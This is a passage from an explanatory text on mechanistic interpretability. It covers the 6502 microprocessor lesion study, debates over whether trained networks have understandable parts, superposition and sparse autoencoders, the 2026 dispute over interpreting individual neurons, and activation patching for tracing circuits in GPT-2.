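The radio was a thought experiment, but *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports a real experiment on the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope, recovered the connections between its 3,510 transistors, and written a simulator that reproduces every transistor's state. Jonas and Kording ran the simulator with three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed the results as neuroscientists would analyse recordings from a brain.

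Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, such as one that adds the numbers held in two small stores called registers. A successful analysis should have led towards that explanation.

For the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording jammed each transistor in the "on" state and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, which one game happened to need while starting up, so they are not dedicated to *Donkey Kong* or any other game. The 1,565 that made no difference might still matter later in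 a game, or have a backup.

The other methods also found real patterns without finding the explanation:

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups with different roles, including transistors that store a value | How the groups work together to carry out an instruction |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relation for a few transistors | The transistors' actual jobs, which had no direct connection with brightness |
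| Looking for joint patterns in 64 transistors | Weak relations between pairs but strong patterns across the group | The simple interactions behind the patterns |
| Averaging activity over areas of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The flow of information, of which the rhythms are by-products |
| Testing whether one area's past activity helps predict another's | Some true influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall* |
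| Summarising all the transistors in six signals | Signals that matched the clock and the switching between reading and writing memory | What the chip does with the data |

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains, but they point out that most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor and no randomness, and the experimenters could record and change everything in it. Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

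They concede a more damaging problem with their experiment, which is that starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. The lesions would have been more informative if the experimenters had been able to make the processor repeat one arithmetic operation, and they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. They also had no measure of understanding. They judged that their results fell well short of the textbook account, but they did not ask whether someone could use the results to repair a broken chip.

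Later work has moved the question to trained networks. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) tests neuroscience's methods on these networks instead of a processor, while *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) borrows such methods to explain the networks themselves. How well a borrowed method worked on the 6502 is therefore relevant to its use on networks.

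The chip has parts, so the analysis failed because of the tools and how Jonas and Kording applied them. The people who removed the watermark for Becker and colleagues also started from a complete list of connections, and they succeeded. Their task was narrower, but knowing which parts a designer was likely to have used probably explains much of their success.

### A circuit that nobody designed

That kind of prior knowledge is less useful when no designer has chosen the parts. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to configure a chip whose cells can be reconnected by loading a new file. A program generated random configurations for a ten-by-ten block of cells, tested each on the physical chip, and bred new configurations from the best. As Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) recounts, the aim was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and after thousands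 of generations the circuit could do it without a clock or external components.

An engineer would normally want a clock for this task, because the circuit has to distinguish lengths of time far longer than the delays of its own parts. The cells react in billionths of a second, while each pulse of the lower tone lasts half a millisecond.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, held cells at a constant value to find which ones mattered. Many made no difference, but performance suffered when Thompson held constant some cells that had no wired path to the working part of the circuit. These cells must have influenced the others in some way that the configuration file did not record, perhaps through the power supply or electrical interference between neighbours. In later measurements, the circuit seemed inactive during each pulse, yet within a fraction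 of a microsecond of the pulse's end, its behaviour depended on how long the pulse had lasted.

Digital engineers give up some of what the silicon can do in exchange for parts they can explain. They use a clock to make every cell wait until voltages have settled, which lets them ignore most of the physics in between and treat each cell as a simple logical switch. Thompson's program, by contrast, scored configurations only on how well they told the tones apart, so nothing in the score favoured cells that worked independently.

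Thompson's expertise in electronics was enough to find which cells were necessary and to rule out some explanations, but not to give the kind of step-by-step account that can be given for a kettle. Thompson also lacked the complete diagram that de Kleer and Williams's method requires.

A trained network does have such a diagram, because one neuron can affect another only through arithmetic that appears in the model's files. Like the 6502, it has no equivalent of interference between neighbouring cells. But ordinary training, like Thompson's program, rewards performance and does not require separable parts. Researchers disagree about whether such parts develop anyway.

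### The case that trained networks fail

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should stop expecting to reverse-engineer neural networks piece by piece. They class large models with the weather, living things and minds as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and psychologists seldom explain a person's choice neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own choices, such as why they parked in one space and not the one beside it. Hendrycks and Hiscott would likewise start from a model's overall characteristics and work down, studying patterns of activity spread across many neurons.

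The weather analogy supports choosing a level of description more than it rules out parts. Meteorologists ignore molecules but divide the atmosphere into fronts and pressure systems, which they can do because most molecular detail averages out. Simon's rooms can be treated as parts for the same reason. Having many weak connections does not show that a system lacks parts either, since near-decomposability requires the connections between groups to be weak. Their combined effect must also be weak, and that has to be measured.

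Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, and infer that we can learn less from individual components than from how they are organised. The example of the two pumps is a reason to be cautious about this inference. A model may keep working without a layer because the work is spread so widely that no layer has a job of its own, or because two layers do the same well-defined job. Removing one layer cannot distinguish these cases.

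Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from size is harder to answer. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could condense its behaviour into a paragraph, since a much smaller program could then presumably do the same work. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that problem long ago. A summary of only the main patterns would leave out the unusual cases, where a system is most likely to be dangerous.

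Engineers' explanations do not fit into a paragraph either. No one can keep a whole airliner in mind. Its documentation runs to many volumes, and a mechanic opens the one on hydraulics when the hydraulics fail. A part-by-part explanation can be enormous, but each part must be small enough to understand, and the connections between parts must be few enough to list. The warning about unusual cases still applies, because a summary that holds only for typical inputs is poor support for a safety claim.

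Lillicrap and Kording (2019) give the argument from size a clearer basis in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go, despite many instructional books, and each added rule seems to leave a great deal to learn. They attribute this to the world that a network learns from. A person knows that balloons are rubber or foil, that clowns hold them, and that there is a song about red ones, and nobody could derive these facts from a principle. People recognise about 30,000 categories of object and know similar collections of facts about most of them. As of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not interpret even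 the compressed versions.

Simon had illustrated the general principle with a square of 64 letters containing repeated patterns, which he rewrote in 35 symbols by naming each pattern. If nothing in a structure repeats or follows from anything else, no description of it can be shorter than the structure itself.

Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend understanding how a network learns. The code that defines and trains an image classifier is fewer than a hundred lines long, and students can understand it. In Simon's terms, this replaces a blueprint with a recipe. A recipe helps someone make a different model, but it is less help with a fault in an existing one. Pomerleau knew how the driving network was built and trained, but he did not know that it relied on grass.

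The balloon argument shows that no short text can replace a network that contains a great deal of knowledge about the world, but it leaves open whether the way the network stores and uses that knowledge is also irregular. A librarian can explain a library's catalogue, shelving and loans without reciting the books. Similarly, if a network looks up thousands of facts by the same procedure, a short text may be enough to explain the procedure. If each fact has its own route to the output, there is little to explain beyond the list of facts. Lillicrap and Kording do not claim to have ruled out the first possibility. They say that people may one day understand an ImageNet network in a meaningful way, and suggest that others look for a proof that this is impossible.

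### Reasons to expect something explainable

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the fact that networks succeed on inputs they have never seen. A network can do so only by exploiting regularities in its training data, and a regularity is by definition something that allows a shorter description. Networks trained on randomised data can memorise it but have no regularities to generalise from. A network that generalises must therefore contain some structure, and a correct explanation has to match the network's internal computation.

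Experiments give some support to the link between generalising and simplicity. In grokking, a network apparently memorises examples for a long stretch of training, then quite suddenly begins to handle new ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall at this transition. So the number of weights does not fix the length of the shortest description, and researchers can at least estimate how that length changes.

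But people cannot always understand a short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. They also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. They worry most about what they call alien concepts, which a model needs for its work but which people could not understand, however they were translated.

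Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that such concepts are rare or unimportant "explanatory optimism". In its strong form, people could understand everything that matters to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that either form is true, and they leave the class of systems undefined. They do establish that if even the weak form is false, attempts to explain networks to people will run into a barrier that better tools cannot remove.

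In another reply, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) accept Lillicrap and Kording's interest in training and try to turn it into a theory. They say in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden. They expect a "learning mechanics" that predicts averages and other coarse statistics, as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure.

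Lillicrap and Kording had objected to that comparison because atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and keep traces of a lifetime. But researchers have since found some aggregate laws that hold for networks. One concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With the usual way of scaling a network, the best rate changes as the layers get wider. Theorists worked out a different scaling under which it stays nearly constant, so engineers can find a good rate on a small model and use it for a large one. Other studies have found that networks with different designs and training data form similar internal representations, though the measured similarity depends heavily on the method of comparison.

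Results like these are evidence that trained networks have structure, but they do not identify any parts, just as one can know the average temperature of every room in a building without knowing what anyone does there. Jamie Simon and colleagues recognise this, and compare their project to physics and the search for mechanisms inside particular networks to biology. They also expect that building up to a theory of large language models will take considerable time.

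They list assumptions about decomposition that researchers often leave unstated, and they want a theory that says when each one holds and when it fails. Locality is the assumption that a given piece of work happens in a particular subset of a network's components. Sparsity is the assumption that each part matters for only a small fraction of inputs. Compositionality is the assumption that complicated computations consist of simpler, modular ones.

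Researchers can also test these assumptions directly on a finished model. They can alter one proposed part, measure how much the activity changes inside and outside it, and see whether the ratio is closer to 100 to 1 or to 1 to 1. They can remove parts in pairs to look for backups, and repeat the tests on unusual inputs. These tests require a list of proposed parts. Individual neurons are the obvious candidates, but if networks store features in superposition, measuring the couplings between neurons may be like pairing A1 with B1 and concluding that the building has no rooms.

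## What are the parts of a trained network?

Every trained network has named parts, because a programmer had to name them in the code. Most large language models are transformers, and their code defines layers, attention heads and neurons. But the programmer writes this code before training, when the weights are still random. The same code can produce a model of French or a model of protein sequences, depending on the training data, so it cannot specify what any layer or neuron is for.

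### Layers and attention heads

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Within a layer, attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a block of neurons works on each token separately.

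*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer with four layers of six heads each. One head in the second layer gives most of its attention, on average, to the token just before the current one. Researchers call this a previous-token head. Many of the other heads, including some in the same layer, also give the previous token a good deal of attention, although the name makes the first head sound like a part with its own function.

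A transformer's arithmetic allows this sharing. A layer adds together what its heads produce, so later layers receive the same numbers whether one head produced a result or three heads each produced a third of it. Layers can share work too, since they all add to the same list of numbers. Training does nothing to confine each job to one head or layer.

### Neurons

Neurons are smaller compartments, and researchers hoped at first that each would have one job. They looked for the images or texts that activated a neuron most strongly and asked what these had in common. This often worked in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, but one neuron responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A dashboard light that came on for either low oil or an open door would pose the same problem,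 because the driver would have to look elsewhere to find out which it was.

Neurons in language models seemed harder to explain. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, as Nick Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). That year, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7 per cent, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activation.

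*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar result for AlexNet, an image network. It compared explanations based on single neurons with explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the activations of many neurons vary most. The neuron-based explanations were less complete and harder for people to interpret.

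These scores come from old or very small models, measured with the tools available at the time. They led many researchers to give up on single neurons and look for units spread across many neurons.

### Features that share neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in networks small enough to analyse completely. In this account, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, so it can involve many neurons.

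Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Their activations are two numbers, which we can plot as a point on a sheet of paper. Suppose the network has to represent three features of a picture: a cat, a car and a pair of dice. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, but three arrows fit on the page at 120 degrees to one another:

- Cat: (1, 0)
- Car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Dice: (−0.5, −0.87)

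The network represents a picture by adding up the arrows for the features in it. To read a feature back, it multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's arrow, adds the two products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

| In the picture | Activations | Cat reading | Car reading | Dice reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5, so 0 | −0.5, so 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, so 0 |
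| Cat and a faint car (strength 0.4) | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8 | −0.1, so 0 | −0.7, so 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readings are perfect. When two are present, they interfere, so each appears at half strength or the fainter one disappears. When all three are present, their arrows cancel and the readings are the same as for an empty picture.

This trade-off is more worthwhile when the features are rare. If each feature appears independently in one picture in a hundred, about 1 per cent of the pictures that contain any of them contain two or more. If each appears in half of all pictures, the figure is 57 per cent. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks packed features together when the features were rare, sometimes in triangles. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles,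 so each pair interferes much less than in this example.

Neither neuron in the example responds to only one feature. The second has a value of 0.87 for a car and −0.87 for dice, even though the two features are distinct. But a neuron can also respond to several things for reasons unrelated to a shortage of neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* therefore distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it.

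### Recovering the features

If superposition is right, researchers need to recover the arrows from recorded activations without knowing how many there are. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It has a large dictionary of directions, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, each of length one. Given the original network's activations *x*, it chooses a strength *f* of zero or more for each direction, and rebuilds the activations as a sum:

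x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant starting point. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for choosing strengths so as to minimise this quantity, averaged over many inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, so it penalises inaccuracy. The activations (1, 0) can be described exactly as one cat or as 1.2 cats plus 0.2 cars plus 0.2 dice, because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel. The first term is zero for both descriptions, so it doesn't distinguish them. The second term adds up the strengths, which come to 1 for the first description and 1.6 for the second, so it favours the simpler one. The arrows must have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce this penalty by lengthening them and shrinking the strengths.

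The number λ sets how strongly training favors simplicity over accuracy. With λ at 0.1, the lowest total for a picture of one cat comes from a strength of 0.95, so training teaches the autoencoder to report a strength that is slightly too low. Some later versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, and found features that people could recognise, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers have continued to release such dictionaries. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of models, listed dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

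To measure what a dictionary leaves out, researchers can replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and run the rest of the model as usual. OpenAI did this at a single layer of GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million features. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 would have after 10 per cent of its training computation. It would still have written fluent text, because late training brings small improvements, but it lost the improvements that came from the other 90 per cent of the computation.

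Dictionaries have other weaknesses as parts lists. Larger dictionaries tend to have narrower features, and two dictionaries trained on the same activations can differ. Labels for the same feature can differ too. On Neuronpedia, one feature of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, has two descriptions written by different AI models. One describes it as "tech product and industry news" and the other as a detector of headings and section titles. Both might be partly right, but they predict different responses to a heading in a cookery book. Sparse autoencoders have also done worse than simple baselines on a practical test called AxBench, as *Methodological disaster zone* notes.

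Even a perfect dictionary would leave a problem with the connections between features. In the triangle, anything that reads the car arrow also receives −0.5 from the cat arrow. Someone listing the connections would record a link from cats to whatever cars trigger, even if no picture ever contained both. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such links interference weights when they are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour, and train a one-layer transformer to study them. Interference weights arise because features must pass through the residual stream, which has far fewer numbers than there are features.

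The assumption that a feature is a direction may be too simple. If it holds, adding more of a direction to a model's activations should strengthen the same feature, and adding two directions should produce both features. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the amount added, and two directions that each produced one behaviour when added alone but an unrelated one when added together. Hewitt set out to find such directions, so they show what a model can do with a direction more than what its own features usually do. Hewitt also accepts that treating concepts as directions often works well.

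### Splitting the weights

A network produces activations while it runs, and an engineer would usually want to know about the machinery that produces them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore divide the weights into parts.

The two-neuron network that compared blood pressure in two arms illustrates such a division. Neuron A had the weights 1 and −1, and neuron B had −1 and 1. We can describe these weights as one operation instead of as two neurons or four separate weights. The operation reads the first input minus the second, then writes that difference to A and its negative to B. For inputs of 12 and 15, the difference is −3, so A receives −3 and B receives 3, as before. Mathematicians call this grid of weights a matrix of rank one, meaning that it reads in one direction and writes in one direction.

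Bushnaq and colleagues write each of a model's weight matrices as a sum of such pieces, which they call subcomponents. Any matrix has endless decompositions of this kind, so they train for one that meets four requirements:

- The pieces must add up to the original weights. A leftover term guarantees this, and training keeps it small.
- On any given input, as few pieces as possible should matter.
- It should be possible to switch off the other pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
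- Each piece should be simple. Besides limiting pieces to rank one, training penalises those that matter on many inputs, which encourages it to separate unrelated jobs.

The third requirement is the strictest. Suppose two pieces push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Switching off both changes nothing, so under a lenient test both would count as unnecessary, even though switching off either one alone would change the output. The requirement also covers the cellar with two pumps, because an investigator who had marked both as unnecessary would have to switch off both, and the cellar would flood.

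Testing every combination would take far too long. During training, a separate network estimates how much each piece matters at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then switches off random combinations of the pieces that seem unneeded, and also searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Their method could use up to 38,912 pieces and used 9,972. On average, 205 of those mattered at any one token. Many of the pieces were easy to describe. One responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another to punctuation, spaces and similar gaps between words.

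They also found what looks like the real part behind the previous-token head. A head's attention to each earlier token depends on how well a *query* from the current token matches a *key* from the earlier one. One piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights match most strongly when the two tokens are close together. Both pieces extend across several heads, and the programmer's code has no name for the pair. Removing that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the others made very little difference.

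The number of pieces also seems to depend more on the network than on the researcher. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original number, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In contrast, the number of features used by transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders, grew almost in proportion to the number available.

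The explanation is far from complete. With every piece switched on and only the leftover term removed, the model performed as if it had received 82 per cent of its training. With random amounts of the supposedly unneeded pieces switched off, the figure fell to 27 per cent, and with all of them off, to 12 per cent or less. Switching them off would not have lowered the figure if they had been unnecessary. A short search for harmful combinations changed the model's predictions moderately, and a search eight times as long wrecked them, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable. Some pieces also seemed to have two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative, a problem already known from individual neurons.

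### The dispute over neurons

Interest in neurons has since revived. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions using neurons could be as sparse as those using sparse-autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata, who had helped to popularise the cat-and-car neuron, published an essay arguing that researchers in the field had misread their own evidence.

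Neurons in many current models can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or *poles*, separately. He estimates from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

The essay offers other explanations for the most famous cases. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, the neuron seemed to respond to two unrelated things because people described it in their own categories, much as someone might wrongly think a kettle measures the temperature of its water. This explanation can be tested, because the neuron should also respond to the same V in a picture without a cat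 or car.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion about neurons in language models to the way those neurons change during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary design improvements, without making it larger or changing its data, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

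The model, the tools and the definition of success all changed between 2023 and 2026, so the figures of 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent can't be compared directly. To count towards the 2023 figure, an explanation had to account for most of a neuron's variation, including its weak activations. The 2026 figure depends on a judgement about what counts as one job, and someone could reasonably count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two. Cammarata says the figure depends on such choices and calls it a broad pointer. He included it because early readers felt lost without a number.

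Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a reason to define what a neuron does by its output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the software is called John the Ripper. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so not all the evidence for neurons comes from Cammarata's employer.

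That employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences, and it gains if people believe that networks are easy to read. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But the essay isn't simply an advertisement for Goodfire's existing methods. The company built its earlier tool for Llama 3 on sparse autoencoders, as its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* explains, and several of the researchers who split the weights also work there.

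### Testing the claim on more models

A technical paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons. They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen blocks to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

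A small rise in loss can mean a large setback in training. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of just under 5 per cent was equivalent to losing 73 per cent of the training. That conversion doesn't carry over to a much larger model, but it is a reason not to treat 2.9 per cent as negligible.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. *NeuronScope* (2026) had used several agents in a similar way to separate the different meanings of polysemantic neurons. Tigges and colleagues then tested the descriptions:

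- A second AI model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
- Agents used descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

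The first test is easy to pass. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the vaguer description "American places" would also distinguish the passages that activate the neuron from most random text. The second test is much closer to an engineer's test, because a wrong description would leave the damage unrepaired. But it involves only one neuron at a time. If descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, their errors might cancel out or accumulate.

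The results for dropping activations came from one model. A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 models, and measured how many neurons each had to keep at every token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Larger models in each family of ordinary, non-expert models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons rose:

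| Family | Size of models (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one block that is active for every token. If that block's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the active neurons together would have reduced the figure to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sent similar tokens to the same block. The group has not yet checked whether this happens in Goodfire's test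 model.

Superposition may also occur in some parts of a network but not others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because packing features everywhere would cause too much interference. The residual stream needs compression more because, in the small transformer that Linsefors helped to decompose, it has only 768 numbers to record which of 50,277 tokens the model is reading, whereas each layer has 3,072 neurons. Linsefors adds that the decomposition found fewer pieces in the blocks of neurons than there were neurons. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons even if features overlap in the residual stream.

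### Labelling every part is not explaining the whole

The critics quoted by MIT Technology Review mostly objected to the conclusions people drew from the essay. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand under 0.01 per cent of how the best models work inside, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Nanda's team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata has agreed that some readers took the claims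 too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things, so they need not conflict. Cammarata counts neurons with a recognisable main job, while Hilton estimates how much of the model's working anyone understands. Every transistor in the 6502 processor is a switch, so 100 per cent of the parts have a correct label, but those labels do not explain how the transistors carry out an instruction together.

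A plausible label is also weak evidence that a part is real. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers also test labels on the text they have, and a description that fits a neuron's strongest responses to ordinary text may not cover what the neuron does in an unusual conversation. This matters because one original aim of the field, as testingthewaters (2026) recalled in reply to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen.

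The neuron that promotes "John" has a very clear label, but the label doesn't explain why the model answers a particular question with "John". Explaining that requires finding out what made the neuron fire, which other neurons promoted the same word, and which suppressed it.

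## How is one behaviour traced through a trained network?

To find out why a network gives one answer and not another, researchers usually run it on two nearly identical inputs that lead to different answers, then look for the activations that account for the difference. A *circuit* is the set of connected components they identify. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the work as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into components, propose what each one does, and test the proposal on the network itself. If the test fails, they revise the components or the proposal and try again.

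### The procedure, step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences about two people. In one example, John and Mary go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary".

Researchers begin by choosing a behaviour narrow enough to measure with one number, here the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". An engineer explaining a kettle also starts from what it is for, which its maker decided. But nobody designed GPT-2 to handle the choice between two names as a single job, so researchers are guessing that it does.

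Researchers then pair each sentence with another that differs as little as possible. If the ending becomes "Mary gave a drink to", the right answer changes to "John". The store and the grammar stay the same, so any difference inside the network probably concerns the names. A repairer similarly compares a faulty television with a working one of the same model.

The next step is *activation patching*. The researcher runs the original sentence and records the activations. While running the partner sentence, the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the recorded one and lets the rest of the network carry on. This is like moving a part from a working kettle into a broken one, except that it takes a fraction of a second and damages nothing. The result is the share of the difference that the swap restores:

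share restored = (m_swapped − m_partner) ÷ (m_original − m_partner)

Here *m* is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Suppose *m* is 3 for the original sentence and −3 for its partner, and that swapping one attention head's activation raises the partner's *m* to −0.6. The share is (−0.6 + 3) ÷ (3 + 3), or 0.4. The components' shares need not add up to 1, because if one head passes its result to another, swapping either may restore the same 40 per cent. Similarly, a television repairer can restore the picture by feeding in a good signal at any of several points along the chain.

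This test can find some backups that removal misses. If both of a cellar's pumps are broken, repairing either one dries the cellar, so the test identifies both. But it misses a pump that starts only when the water rises, because that pump was idle during the recorded run.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, few enough to swap one by one. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, each with a separate activation for every token, so Arora and colleagues estimate the effect of each swap instead. They multiply the difference between a neuron's activations on the two sentences by the rate at which the output changes with that neuron's activation. If the activation is 2 for one sentence and 0.5 for the other, and the output changes by 0.2 per unit, the estimate is 0.3. One backward pass through the network, the kind of calculation used in training, gives the rates for all the neurons. The estimates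 can be wrong because the output rarely changes at a constant rate.

Researchers keep the highest-scoring components, work out which ones influence which others, and draw a diagram. De Kleer and Williams's program starts with a diagram, but researchers studying a network have to infer theirs and may get it wrong.

To test it, researchers remove everything else. Arora and colleagues set every component outside the circuit to its average activation over many sentences, then calculate how much of the behaviour remains:

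faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_nothing) ÷ (m_whole − m_nothing)

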